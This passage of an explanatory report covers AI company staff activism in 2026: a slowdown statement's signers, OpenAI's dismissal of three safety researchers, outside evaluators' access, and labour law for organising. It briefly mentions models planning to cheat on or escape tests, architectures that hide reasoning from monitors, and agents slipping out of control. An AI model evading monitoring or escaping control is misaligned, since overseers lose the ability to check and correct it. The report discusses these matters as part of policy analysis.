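|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

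These shares are rough because they rely on LinkedIn profiles, which may be out of date. Google's is probably too high, since the 10,219 employees seem to be Google DeepMind's alone, while the signers include people from Google Cloud and elsewhere in Google. Even Anthropic's share is far below the 91% that OpenAI's staff reached in 2023. But senior people were much more likely to sign than others. Senior signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, several Anthropic co-founders and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. xAI had no comparable group of signers.

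Employees signed for different reasons. The Decoder reported that Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he thought planning was better than panicking in a crisis. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. The number of signatures therefore shows how many employees wanted the option to slow down, but not how many would use it.

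Readers can check many of the named signatures, because the signers discussed them publicly or their employers confirmed them. Readers have to trust the organisers about the anonymous ones. The organisers also knew who was behind at least one pseudonym. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon said that he had signed with his real name and that the organisers had preferred to list him as Roon.

An audit like the one described above would not take long. If 13 of the 267 anonymous signatures at launch were false, an auditor who checked 50 at random would have about a 94% chance of finding at least one of the false ones.

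### How independent the signers were

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the statement alongside his staff. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, also signed, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its language. This involvement by executives and companies raises the question of whether the statement was still an expression of employee voice.

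Anthropic had called in early June for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, so its staff who signed in July were agreeing with their employer and had little reason to expect punishment. OpenAI's involvement raises a different concern, because a company that helps write its employees' request can remove anything that would burden it. The final text does not ask OpenAI or any other company to do anything. Altman did not say which words the company had influenced.

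Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, criticised the wording for a related reason. In comments that thezvi quoted, he objected that the phrase "To realize AI's potential" presents AI as a good thing that needs some extra care. He also thought that "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security failures to human extinction. Thezvi agreed that the language was deliberately ambiguous, but defended it as necessary to get so many important people to sign. That is probably right, because a blunter text would have warned the government more clearly but attracted fewer signatories, and perhaps no companies.

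Meta's staff are a better test of independence than Anthropic's, because the 62 Meta employees on the launch list were publicly disagreeing with the tone of their chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, whereas most Anthropic signers were not disagreeing with theirs. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that Meta's chief scientist signed on the same day that Zuckerberg complained that rival developers' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Meta declined to comment on the statement.

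The anonymous signatures also suggest that management's approval did not reassure everyone. Many came from Anthropic employees, whose chief executive had also signed. Some signers may have feared their managers, but others may have wanted to avoid online abuse or trouble with a future employer.

Agreement between staff and management still gives this request more weight. A government that hears only from employees may suspect that they are an unhappy minority, or that their companies would fight any new rules. In this case, two of the companies that would be subject to the rules supported the request, and the people closest to the research said that the danger was real. Tyler Johnston, who founded an AI watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Nolan that such agreement among bitter rivals was a warning to take seriously. Employees can also hold a company to its endorsement if it later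 lobbies against the tools it said it wanted.

The companies may also support a coordinated slowdown partly out of self-interest, since it could protect the leading developers from competitors that are catching up. Joint letters of this kind cannot show what happens to employees who make a demand that their managers oppose.

### What followed

"We Will Not Be Divided" did not stop the Pentagon from designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that threaten the security of military systems. At the end of February, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon. Altman said it included limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would partly match what the signers had wanted. Critics doubted the wording was strict enough. OpenAI had its own reasons to negotiate such limits, including its reputation with customers, so the letter may have made little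 difference. Google later allowed the military to use Gemini on classified networks, despite the separate protest from nearly 600 employees.

Activity increased considerably after "Pacing the Frontier", but much of it had begun earlier. Altman discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials in the week of the letter's launch. Financial Express linked his visit to a 1 August deadline in an executive order that President Trump had signed in June. Nolan reported that the Trump administration had also spent the two months before the letter restricting the release of advanced models.

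In August the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before their general release. This would be a domestic check on finished products, whereas the signers wanted international tools that could also control the pace of research inside companies. Siegler (2026) wrote that month in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the leading companies seemed to have eased off, though they had no formal agreement to do so. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, which accounts for at least part of the lull.

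In September Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow down, and other major developers backed him. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* described a mixed response from policymakers around the world. The July list may have made the essay easier to publish, because Amodei already knew that senior researchers at rival companies shared some of his concerns. But he had signed the list himself, and even before the list existed, his company had argued for a way to pause.

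Outside experts also published open letters that autumn. Pielemeier compared "Pacing the Frontier" with three of them, two of which he described as responses to the industry's increasingly urgent calls for outside scrutiny. All four groups wanted independent oversight of AI, but they had organised separately and few people had signed more than one letter, which Pielemeier saw as a serious lack of coordination. As a result, officials received four different sets of requests, only one of which came from people who build the models.

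The signers do not seem to have faced general retaliation. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had signed "Pacing the Frontier" under their own names, but the company had endorsed the statement, so their signatures were probably not the reason.

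## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

OpenAI dismissed three AI safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers deny sharing company secrets and believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter.

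### What the three worked on

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and researchers call this text the chain of thought. Reading it can reveal that a model is planning to cheat on a test or escape from it. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak co-led a paper that urged developers to keep the chain of thought readable, and Wang was a co-author.

A developer could also build a model that does more of its reasoning internally and writes less of it down. Such a model might be more capable, but it would be harder to monitor. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that staff at AI companies were discussing work on such designs in the summer of 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies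 avoid these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

By August, Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets from it before sharing it.

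Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs of OpenAI's agents, and Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak complained inside the company that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property.

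Wang had signed "Pacing the Frontier", and the letter the three later wrote credits her with coining "pacing" to mean slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up.

All three had also voiced alarm publicly. Thezvi quotes a post in which Balesni put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10%. In another, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

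### From a press leak to the dismissals

On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak. The company already had reason to worry about spying. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, the dismissals came weeks after the arrest of a man accused of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI.

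Later in September, OpenAI's security team interviewed Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators suspected Greenblatt was the source of the leak and wanted to read the researchers' Signal messages to him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages, a setting that deletes each message after a chosen time. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

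About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. on the same day and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal dates this to 1 October, while most reports give only the week. Korbak says he met with the head of safety, after which a guard took his badge and walked him out. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) includes his full account.

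The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October, without naming the researchers. One of its reporters then identified the three, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. An OpenAI spokesperson said the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

The three said nothing in public for a week. They wrote to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, and a research leader responded in a memo to staff on 7 October. They published the letter on 8 October. As Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes, they denied being the source of the Astra story and asked OpenAI for three things:

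- to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, and not use the dismissals as a pretext for dropping them
- to keep its most advanced models monitorable
- to support open dialogue between its safety researchers and outside ones

OpenAI followed with a public statement on 9 October, which Financial Express reproduced in full in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and agreed that models should stay monitorable. It stood by the dismissals and said it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described in their letter, but did not say what the breach was.

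### The two accounts side by side

OpenAI has given most of its position in public statements and in replies to the Wall Street Journal and NPR, the US public radio network. KJZZ carried the NPR report as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. The researchers have given their side in their letter, posts and interviews.

| | OpenAI | The three researchers | What is public |
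|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Breaches of clear policies on sensitive information, more than once, and not for raising concerns | A pretext for punishing safety work or contact with outsiders | No investigation findings |
| Sharing secrets | They mishandled sensitive information, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator | None of them ever gave confidential information to anyone outside | None of the material at issue |
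| Signal | Not an approved channel, but not the only reason | Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice | Both sides accept that they used Signal, but OpenAI has not published its rule |
| Wang and an executive's email | No problem with the access itself | OpenAI told her she was dismissed for repeated access; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | No access records |
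| Written reasons | No public claim to have given any | None received | None |

The dismissals, the letter, OpenAI's statements and the three researchers' earlier safety work are documented. Only the researchers have described what OpenAI told each of them, because OpenAI says it generally keeps individual employment matters private.

Some of the missing evidence would be easy to check. OpenAI's mail system should have a record of whether Wang opened one sensitive email or many. The Signal messages are harder to check, because any that have disappeared can't be used to prove a leak or to clear the people who sent them.

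Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent OpenAI eleven sets of questions on 29 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason to dismiss them. They also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information.

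The deadline was 13 November, and by early December there was no public sign of a reply. The twenty Democrats could not compel a reply because their party was in the minority. They will control the House from January 2027, and a committee could then demand documents.

### How a court would look for pretext

A pretext is a stated reason for a dismissal that hides the real one. Most US technology staff work at will, so a pretext supports a legal claim only if the hidden reason is unlawful, such as punishing a protected report. It is uncertain whether any of the three researchers made a protected report, because the whistleblower statutes may not cover arguing inside a company against a model design that breaks no law.

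In many US employment cases, the employee first presents some evidence of an unlawful motive. The employer then gives a lawful reason, and the employee tries to show that it was not the real reason. California's general whistleblower law is more favourable to employees because, as under SB 53, a protected report need only have contributed to the dismissal. Courts look at much the same evidence under both approaches.

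OpenAI's investigators could also have sincerely but wrongly concluded that the three had leaked secrets. In that case, the dismissals would have been unjust, but the stated reason would not have been a pretext. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Balesni as partly wishing that the cause was a badly run investigation, "mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep" after a turbulent summer.

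A court would also have to judge each dismissal separately, because the reason given for one could be genuine and the reason given for another a pretext. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, while Wang says it objected to her use of an executive's inbox.

A dismissal soon after a protected report looks suspicious, and California presumes retaliation if the dismissal comes within 90 days of the report. For a dismissal on 1 October, that period began on 3 July. The presumption would apply to Balesni's August proposal and Korbak's complaints about METR's access if the law counted either as a protected report. But the dismissals came only 30 days after the press leak, so the timing fits OpenAI's account too.

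OpenAI's case is somewhat stronger because the three had been openly critical before the leak and had kept their jobs. The company had even put Korbak on the team that worked with METR. But METR's report had embarrassed OpenAI in late August, only about five weeks before the company dismissed Korbak, who had helped the investigators.

Courts are wary of employers whose reasons change. OpenAI has said from the start that the three mishandled sensitive information, but it has since added to that account. On 1 October a spokesperson said they had breached policies on "accessing and handling" the information. On 9 October the company added a further breach of trust, and it later described a "pattern of misconduct". These could be new reasons or more detail about the original one. An investigation report dated before the dismissals would show which they are.

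Wang's case is the most awkward for OpenAI on this test. She says the company told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email, but its spokeswoman later told the Wall Street Journal that the access itself was not a problem. Both statements could be true if OpenAI objected to what Wang did with an email after opening it. She says she did not share its contents, and OpenAI has not publicly accused her of doing so.

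How an employer treats others who did the same thing is often the most revealing test, because a genuine rule should apply to everyone. OpenAI also interviewed other people about the leak, but has not said whether any of them had used disappearing messages or what happened to them. If ten employees had used Signal to talk to outsiders and OpenAI dismissed only the three safety advocates, that would be strong evidence for the researchers' account, whereas dismissing all ten would be strong evidence against it.

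OpenAI's past dismissals can be read either way. Woo and Palazzolo (2024), in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, reported that the company had dismissed the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. This suggests that OpenAI has for years treated suspected leaks as grounds for dismissal. But both men had worked on safety. According to *OpenAI #8*, the main official reason for dismissing Aschenbrenner was that he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers six months earlier, though he blames a memo about security.

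The dismissal of the senior safety executive in January 2026 is also disputed. She had opposed the launch of AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI accused her of discrimination, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The House Democrats have good reason to ask about other dismissals because several involving safety staff are disputed, but those disputes do not show what happened in this case.

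All three researchers say that OpenAI gave them no written reason for their dismissal. A reason recorded at the time is harder to change later. The lack of one proves little by itself, since American employers often avoid written explanations that a lawyer could use against them. Thezvi points out that OpenAI had made itself look worse by telling Aschenbrenner exactly why it dismissed him, so the company may have learned to say less.

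OpenAI's wish to keep employment matters private would explain why it has not published its findings, but not why it would withhold details from the three researchers themselves. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to send the three any specific concerns in writing, and predicted that it would not. OpenAI could have done this without revealing anything to the public.

By early December, there was no public sign that any of the three had sued. Two months is too soon to infer much from this, because most employment claims can be filed considerably later. California sued OpenAI in November over a separate issue, the company's loss of control of AI agents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as accusing the company of putting growth and speed ahead of safety. If the case continues, it may reveal internal records that are also relevant to the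 dismissals.

### When does work with outsiders become a leak?

The researchers wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and had discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. OpenAI says they broke clear policies. Both accounts could be true if managers had tolerated a practice that the written rules forbade.

Suppose an engineer is her company's contact for an outside investigation, and an investigator asks her about the logs. She could send any of these messages:

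1. On the company's Slack, she explains what an entry in the logs means.
2. She sends the same explanation through Signal, with disappearing messages turned on.
3. She warns that the company's next model will write down less of its reasoning, so its logs will be harder to check.
4. She describes the design that causes this.

The first message is part of her job, and the fourth is a leak unless somebody has authorised it. The other two are less clear. In the second, she shares approved information through an unapproved channel. In the third, she gives a useful safety warning but also reveals something about an unreleased design to an outsider. OpenAI has not said which kind of message it objects to, or whether each of the three researchers sent one.

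Greenblatt's several roles made it harder to tell which discussions were permitted. He worked for Redwood, helped METR with its investigation and campaigned for limits on model design. Korbak's job gave him reason to discuss the logs with Greenblatt, and Balesni says he had permission to discuss the proposal. Someone who knows about both subjects can easily move from one to the other in conversation.

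OpenAI has legitimate reasons to be strict. A new model design can be very valuable to a rival, and disappearing messages stop a company from checking what its staff sent. A company facing official inquiries may also have a legal duty to keep records. Encryption protects messages from hackers, but a company can provide an encrypted channel that keeps a copy. Staff would then have little reason to use their own phones for this work.

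OpenAI's written policy on raising concerns protects reports to government bodies and treats leaks to the media as misconduct, but it does not settle how to treat disclosures to an outside evaluator. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". That would be sensible whichever side is right about the dismissals.

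### What Anthropic and OpenAI let staff tell evaluators

In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR staff what it called "employee-like access", including hardware, office space and internal tools. The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, which the company considers especially likely to leak.

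This rule is much clearer than anything OpenAI is known to have given the three researchers. An Anthropic engineer can assume she may answer METR's question unless the subject is on the list. In the example above, she could send the first message but not the fourth.

The third message would still be a problem. A warning that a planned model will be harder to monitor partly describes its architecture, and this was the danger that worried Balesni and Korbak. Anthropic could solve this by letting staff tell METR about the effects of a design without describing how it works. For example, staff could say that the next model will show about half as much of its reasoning, which would give METR something to investigate without revealing to a rival how to build the model.

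OpenAI announced later in October that it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. No public statement describes what ordinary staff could tell the researchers during the pilot.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms Apollo published for its six-person team, which will spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo can publish information based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

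Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report, adds that Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who contacts them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read internal Slack and that only two of the four seemed able to speak to employees at all.

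The rule about unapproved employees makes Apollo's team a poor choice for a confidential report. Suppose an engineer outside the approved group wants to tell Apollo about a skipped safety test. Apollo would have to bring in OpenAI before hearing the details, so OpenAI would probably learn that she had tried to speak to an outsider. She would be safer using OpenAI's anonymous Integrity Line, even though OpenAI runs it. An engineer at Anthropic could tell METR directly, according to the published description.

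OpenAI responded that there are no industry standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Some limits are reasonable for a first trial, especially because a single employee's account may be wrong. But Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access, and these terms fall well short of that commitment. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to quietly walk back. Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he had already seen outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access.

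### Has the dismissal silenced other staff?

The researchers warned in their letter that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak later told the Wall Street Journal that he was hearing from colleagues who feared talking to outside groups or raising safety concerns. Wang worried that staff would be too afraid to tell the new auditors what was going on.

These claims are plausible, but the evidence is thin. They are second-hand accounts from people in a dispute with the company, and none of the colleagues said to be frightened has spoken publicly under their own name. People who were afraid would be expected to stay silent, so their silence is weak evidence either way. Thezvi noticed that current OpenAI staff had not commented on the case. They may have been frightened, told not to discuss it, or satisfied with the company's explanation.

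Former employees were more willing to talk. One of them, Girish Sastry, wrote that OpenAI had a habit of giving vague explanations and waiting for the story to fade. Former staff can say this with little risk to their jobs, so their comments are not evidence of how current staff feel.

The dismissals could discourage employees from speaking up even if OpenAI was justified in making them. The engineer in the earlier example has $2 million of unvested equity and would accept an expected loss of up to $200,000, or a 10% chance of dismissal, to talk to an outside evaluator. If she had put that chance at 2% and the news raised her estimate to 12%, her expected loss would rise from $40,000 to $240,000, and she would stay silent.

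A precise public reason might bring her estimate back down. If she learned that a colleague had sent a design document to a rival, she would know that her own conversations were different. Knowing only that there was "a significant breach of trust", she has to avoid anything that might resemble one. OpenAI's assurance that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns is unlikely to change her mind, since a company that had done so would probably say the same thing.

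OpenAI could provide better evidence of the dismissals' effect on its staff by publishing how many reports its Integrity Line received in the months before and after them, and what share were anonymous. A fall in reports, or a sharp rise in the anonymous share, would support the researchers' warning. An independent staff survey would be better still, because the company's figures would not include people who have stopped reporting.

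## Organising under US labour law without a recognised union

An AI researcher fired for arguing against a dangerous but lawful model design may have no claim under a whistleblower law, but she may have one under labour law if she argued alongside a colleague. The National Labor Relations Act (NLRA) of 1935 protects most private-sector employees in the United States when they act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. Labour lawyers call this concerted activity. In November 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, urged staff at AI companies to use it.

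### Alexander's proposal

Alexander argues that AI researchers do not need a recognised union, which normally has to win a secret ballot, because good researchers are scarce and dismissing a group of them would make national news. He values each at tens of millions of dollars. He says two employees could put up a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union" and would have the legal rights they needed. If the word "union" sounded too hostile, they could call themselves a research council.

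Groups of employees at rival companies could also make agreements with each other. Alexander gives the example of OpenAI and Anthropic staff jointly refusing to build a model that is harder to monitor. He believes antitrust law gives workers more freedom to make such agreements than it gives their employers.

He suggests several other aims. Staff could hold companies to the promises they made in September 2026, for example by demanding outside evaluators with employee-level access by a fixed date. They could ask how a company divides its computing power, or how fast AI is taking over its research. They might also make the company more careful about dismissals like OpenAI's in October. Executives could benefit too, since outsiders would be more likely to believe a company's promise if its staff were ready to protest when it was broken.

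The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already supports employees who want to organise. Alexander vouches for the organisers he is in touch with, but does not say how many members the Coalition has.

Earlier campaigns give mixed evidence about how much leverage staff have. In 2018 Google employees circulated an open letter and asked pointed questions at company meetings about Project Maven, which analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. The law professor Kate Andrias recalls in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that Google then announced it would not renew the contract. A 2026 petition by Google staff on military work had no such success. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks companies still fear that staff will see them as "the bad guys", because this would make it harder to keep and hire talent. That is plausible for the few people who could lead the training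 of a new model, but less so for the much larger number who might join a staff group.

### Resign or organise?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who trained new models at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He had left OpenAI earlier the same year. He called the race to superintelligence a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (Financial Express, *‘I resigned from Anthropic’*, 2026). He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but felt they had to reach superintelligence first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

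Coxon left two months before any of his equity would have vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer stood to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, which answered the common suspicion that warnings about AI are marketing. By the next day his post had more than 115 million views.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and kept his job. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Senator Bernie Sanders also backed Coxon and, according to Fortune (2026), said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Few resignations draw this kind of response, and later ones will probably attract less attention.

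Coxon's resignation revived an old argument about whether worried staff should leave. Alexander used the name SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness") for the view that they should quit, whatever their role and however careful their employer. He opposes it. He would prefer a global pause but doubts one will happen. Without one, he thinks the best hope is for the most careful company to stay ahead and use its lead to work on safety, which it could hardly do if everyone who cared about safety had left.

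The blogger thezvi, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that a complete exodus would hurt the careful companies, but does not accept that each additional resignation does. He thinks loud resignations clearly help build support for a pause. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, goes further in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), arguing that Alexander's fallback amounts in practice to racing ahead out of trust in one's own side. Alexander replied that his first choice was still a mutual pause, and his second was a pause agreed among the most safety-minded companies (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*).

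How much a resignation harms safety work depends largely on the person's job. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so his departure did little harm to Anthropic's safety work, whereas a safety researcher might leave behind tests that nobody else would run. Resignation is also hard to undo. An employee who organises first can still resign if the company ignores her, but once she has resigned she can no longer strike or raise the matter at a staff meeting.

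### When two employees are enough

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to engage in "concerted activities" for their "mutual aid or protection". Section 8 forbids employers from interfering with this right, including by dismissing people for using it. The National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, enforces both sections.

Alexander is right that two people are enough, but they don't need a sign, and a sign alone doesn't protect them. In the *Meyers Industries* decisions of the 1980s, the Board defined concerted activity as acting with other employees or on their authority, and not solely for oneself. It included an individual who tries to start group action. So an engineer who asks a colleague to join her in demanding better whistleblower rules can be protected before the colleague answers. This is the most useful part of the law for the first-mover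 problem, because it covers her when she is most exposed.

Under *Wright Line* (1980), the Board's lawyers must still show that the company knew about her protected activity and that it contributed to her dismissal. The company can then escape liability by showing that it would have dismissed her anyway. A private conversation that leaves no trace protects her from discovery but makes the Board's case harder to prove.

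The research council is lawful if staff run it themselves, but it could be illegal if OpenAI set it up, chose its members and discussed working conditions with it. Section 8 forbids employers to dominate or fund a labour organisation, and the Board applied this to company-run employee committees in *Electromation* (1992).

### What "mutual aid or protection" covers

The law protects employees who act together only if they are also seeking something that affects them as employees. The leading case is *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978). Workers at a paper company wanted to hand out a newsletter on company property, in non-working areas and on their own time. The newsletter urged workers to oppose writing a "right-to-work" law into the Texas constitution and criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage. The company objected that it controlled neither matter. The Supreme Court sided with the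 workers because employees may try to improve their position through legislatures and other outside channels. But it added that some causes are too weakly connected with employment to be protected.

US labour law often doesn't protect employees who raise concerns about public safety. In *Orchard Park Health Care Center* (2004), the National Labor Relations Board denied protection to two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in their nursing home, because they had called out of concern for the residents and not about their own working conditions. In *Valley Hospital Medical Center* (2007), it protected a nurse who had publicly criticised staffing levels, even though she also talked about the danger to patients, because staffing levels are a working condition too.

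AI staff who worry about the public are therefore in a stronger legal position if the same problem also makes their own work harder. Alexander considers the objection that human extinction would be very bad for working conditions, but doubts it would succeed because he thinks an event counts only if it harms employment more than it harms everything else. *Eastex* contains no such rule, and the higher minimum wage at issue in that case would have helped many people outside the paper company. His conclusion is probably still right, since a judge could easily call extinction too remote from the terms of anyone's job.

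Whether an objection is linked to working conditions can depend on how staff word it. Wiblin criticises Anthropic for privately circulating a draft federal bill that would override most of the main state AI laws. If Anthropic employees complained that the bill made a catastrophe more likely, the link to their working conditions would be weak. If the bill threatened their protection from retaliation under California's SB 53, and they objected to that, their case would closely resemble *Eastex*.

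### Walking out, and refusing a single task

On a bitterly cold day in January 1959, the furnace failed at a Baltimore machine shop. Seven non-union workers walked out, and the company fired them for leaving without permission. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled that the NLRA protected them, even though they had made no formal demand first and regardless of whether walking out was sensible.

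An AI company's safety testers could stop work in protest if managers cut the team so far that the remaining members had to work every weekend. To keep their legal protection, they would have to stop work completely, because the National Labor Relations Board has long treated refusing some duties while staying at work and on the payroll as an unprotected partial strike. Repeated short stoppages can also lose protection.

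This is a serious problem for AI staff, because many of them would find it most natural to protest by continuing their safety work and refusing everything else. The conditional pledge proposed in May 2026 listed this as one way to take part. A company could lawfully dismiss fifty people for it even if they had an excellent workplace grievance. An individual engineer who refuses harmful work until the company fires her is in an even weaker position, because she is acting alone.

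Under section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act of 1947, employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions for work at the place of employment" are not considered to be on strike, and their employer may not permanently replace them. In *Gateway Coal v. United Mine Workers* (1974), the Supreme Court required objective evidence of the danger as well as an honest belief in it.

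Section 502 covers abnormally dangerous conditions at the workplace, and a model that might harm the world does not make the developer's office abnormally dangerous. The section could help staff if the company told them to check a model's biological advice by handling a live pathogen in a badly equipped laboratory. It would probably not help a colleague who was worried that the model's next user would handle a pathogen at home.

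### What staff can say in public

Employees can take a workplace dispute to the press or to customers, but they can lose protection by attacking the company's product. In 1949, during a contract dispute with a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, some technicians distributed handbills that mocked the station's programmes and did not mention the dispute. The station dismissed ten technicians, and the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals as a response to disloyalty in *NLRB v. Local Union No. 1229* (*Jefferson Standard*, 1953).

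Employees who publicly criticise their employer's product may lose legal protection even if they mention a labour dispute. Employees of a Jimmy John's sandwich franchise who wanted paid sick leave put up posters suggesting that sick workers might be making customers' lunches. In *MikLin Enterprises v. NLRB* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld their dismissals because the posters were so damaging to the product. Other appeals courts have been more tolerant of such criticism.

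AI safety warnings nearly always disparage the product. "Our new model could kill people" closely resembles the Charlotte handbills. An accurate complaint about working conditions, such as "Management has cut our testing team from thirty people to ten, and we can no longer finish the tests", gives readers much the same warning. The NLRA would probably not protect a public statement like Hubinger's, about the chance that AI kills everyone, because it contains no demand about anyone's job.

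Trade secrets also limit what staff can disclose. Staff have a right under the NLRA to discuss pay, discipline, workloads and staffing with each other and with outsiders, even if they have signed a confidentiality agreement. That right does not extend to the design of an unreleased model. In the example above, the testers could tell a journalist the size of their team but not the model's architecture. Test results are harder to classify, so a careful organiser would avoid disclosing them.

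In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the Board also ruled that an employer breaks the law merely by offering employees a severance agreement with broad non-disparagement and confidentiality terms. OpenAI's exit agreements had such terms until 2024, so former staff who were not managers could have challenged them on this ground.

### Who falls outside the Act

The NLRA excludes supervisors. A person is a supervisor if she uses independent judgement to exercise even one of twelve listed powers for the employer, or to effectively recommend its exercise. These powers include hiring, dismissing, promoting, disciplining and assigning work to other employees. In general, a company can dismiss a supervisor for joining her team's protest, even if it could not lawfully dismiss the team members for protesting.

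Courts also exclude managerial employees, who use real discretion in making or carrying out company policy. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court put the professors of a private university in this category because they effectively ran its academic affairs. The Court distinguished them from engineers who lead project teams, whom the Board had treated as ordinary employees despite their planning responsibilities.

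Job titles do not settle the matter. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) profiles Joshua Carroll, a product manager at Google and a core organiser of the Tech Workers Coalition. A product manager with no staff is not a supervisor, though one who sets policy might be managerial. At an AI developer, the likely results are:

- Research engineers and scientists who manage nobody are employees, however senior or well paid. Access to trade secrets does not change this.
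- A technical lead who plans a project and reviews colleagues' code is probably an employee. She becomes a supervisor if she decides who joins the team or who gets promoted.
- Research managers, heads of safety teams and people who write the company's release policy are probably outside the Act.
- Independent contractors, including many outside testers, are outside it.
- Staff on work visas are inside it. Immigration rules also state that H-1B workers do not lose their status merely by joining a strike.

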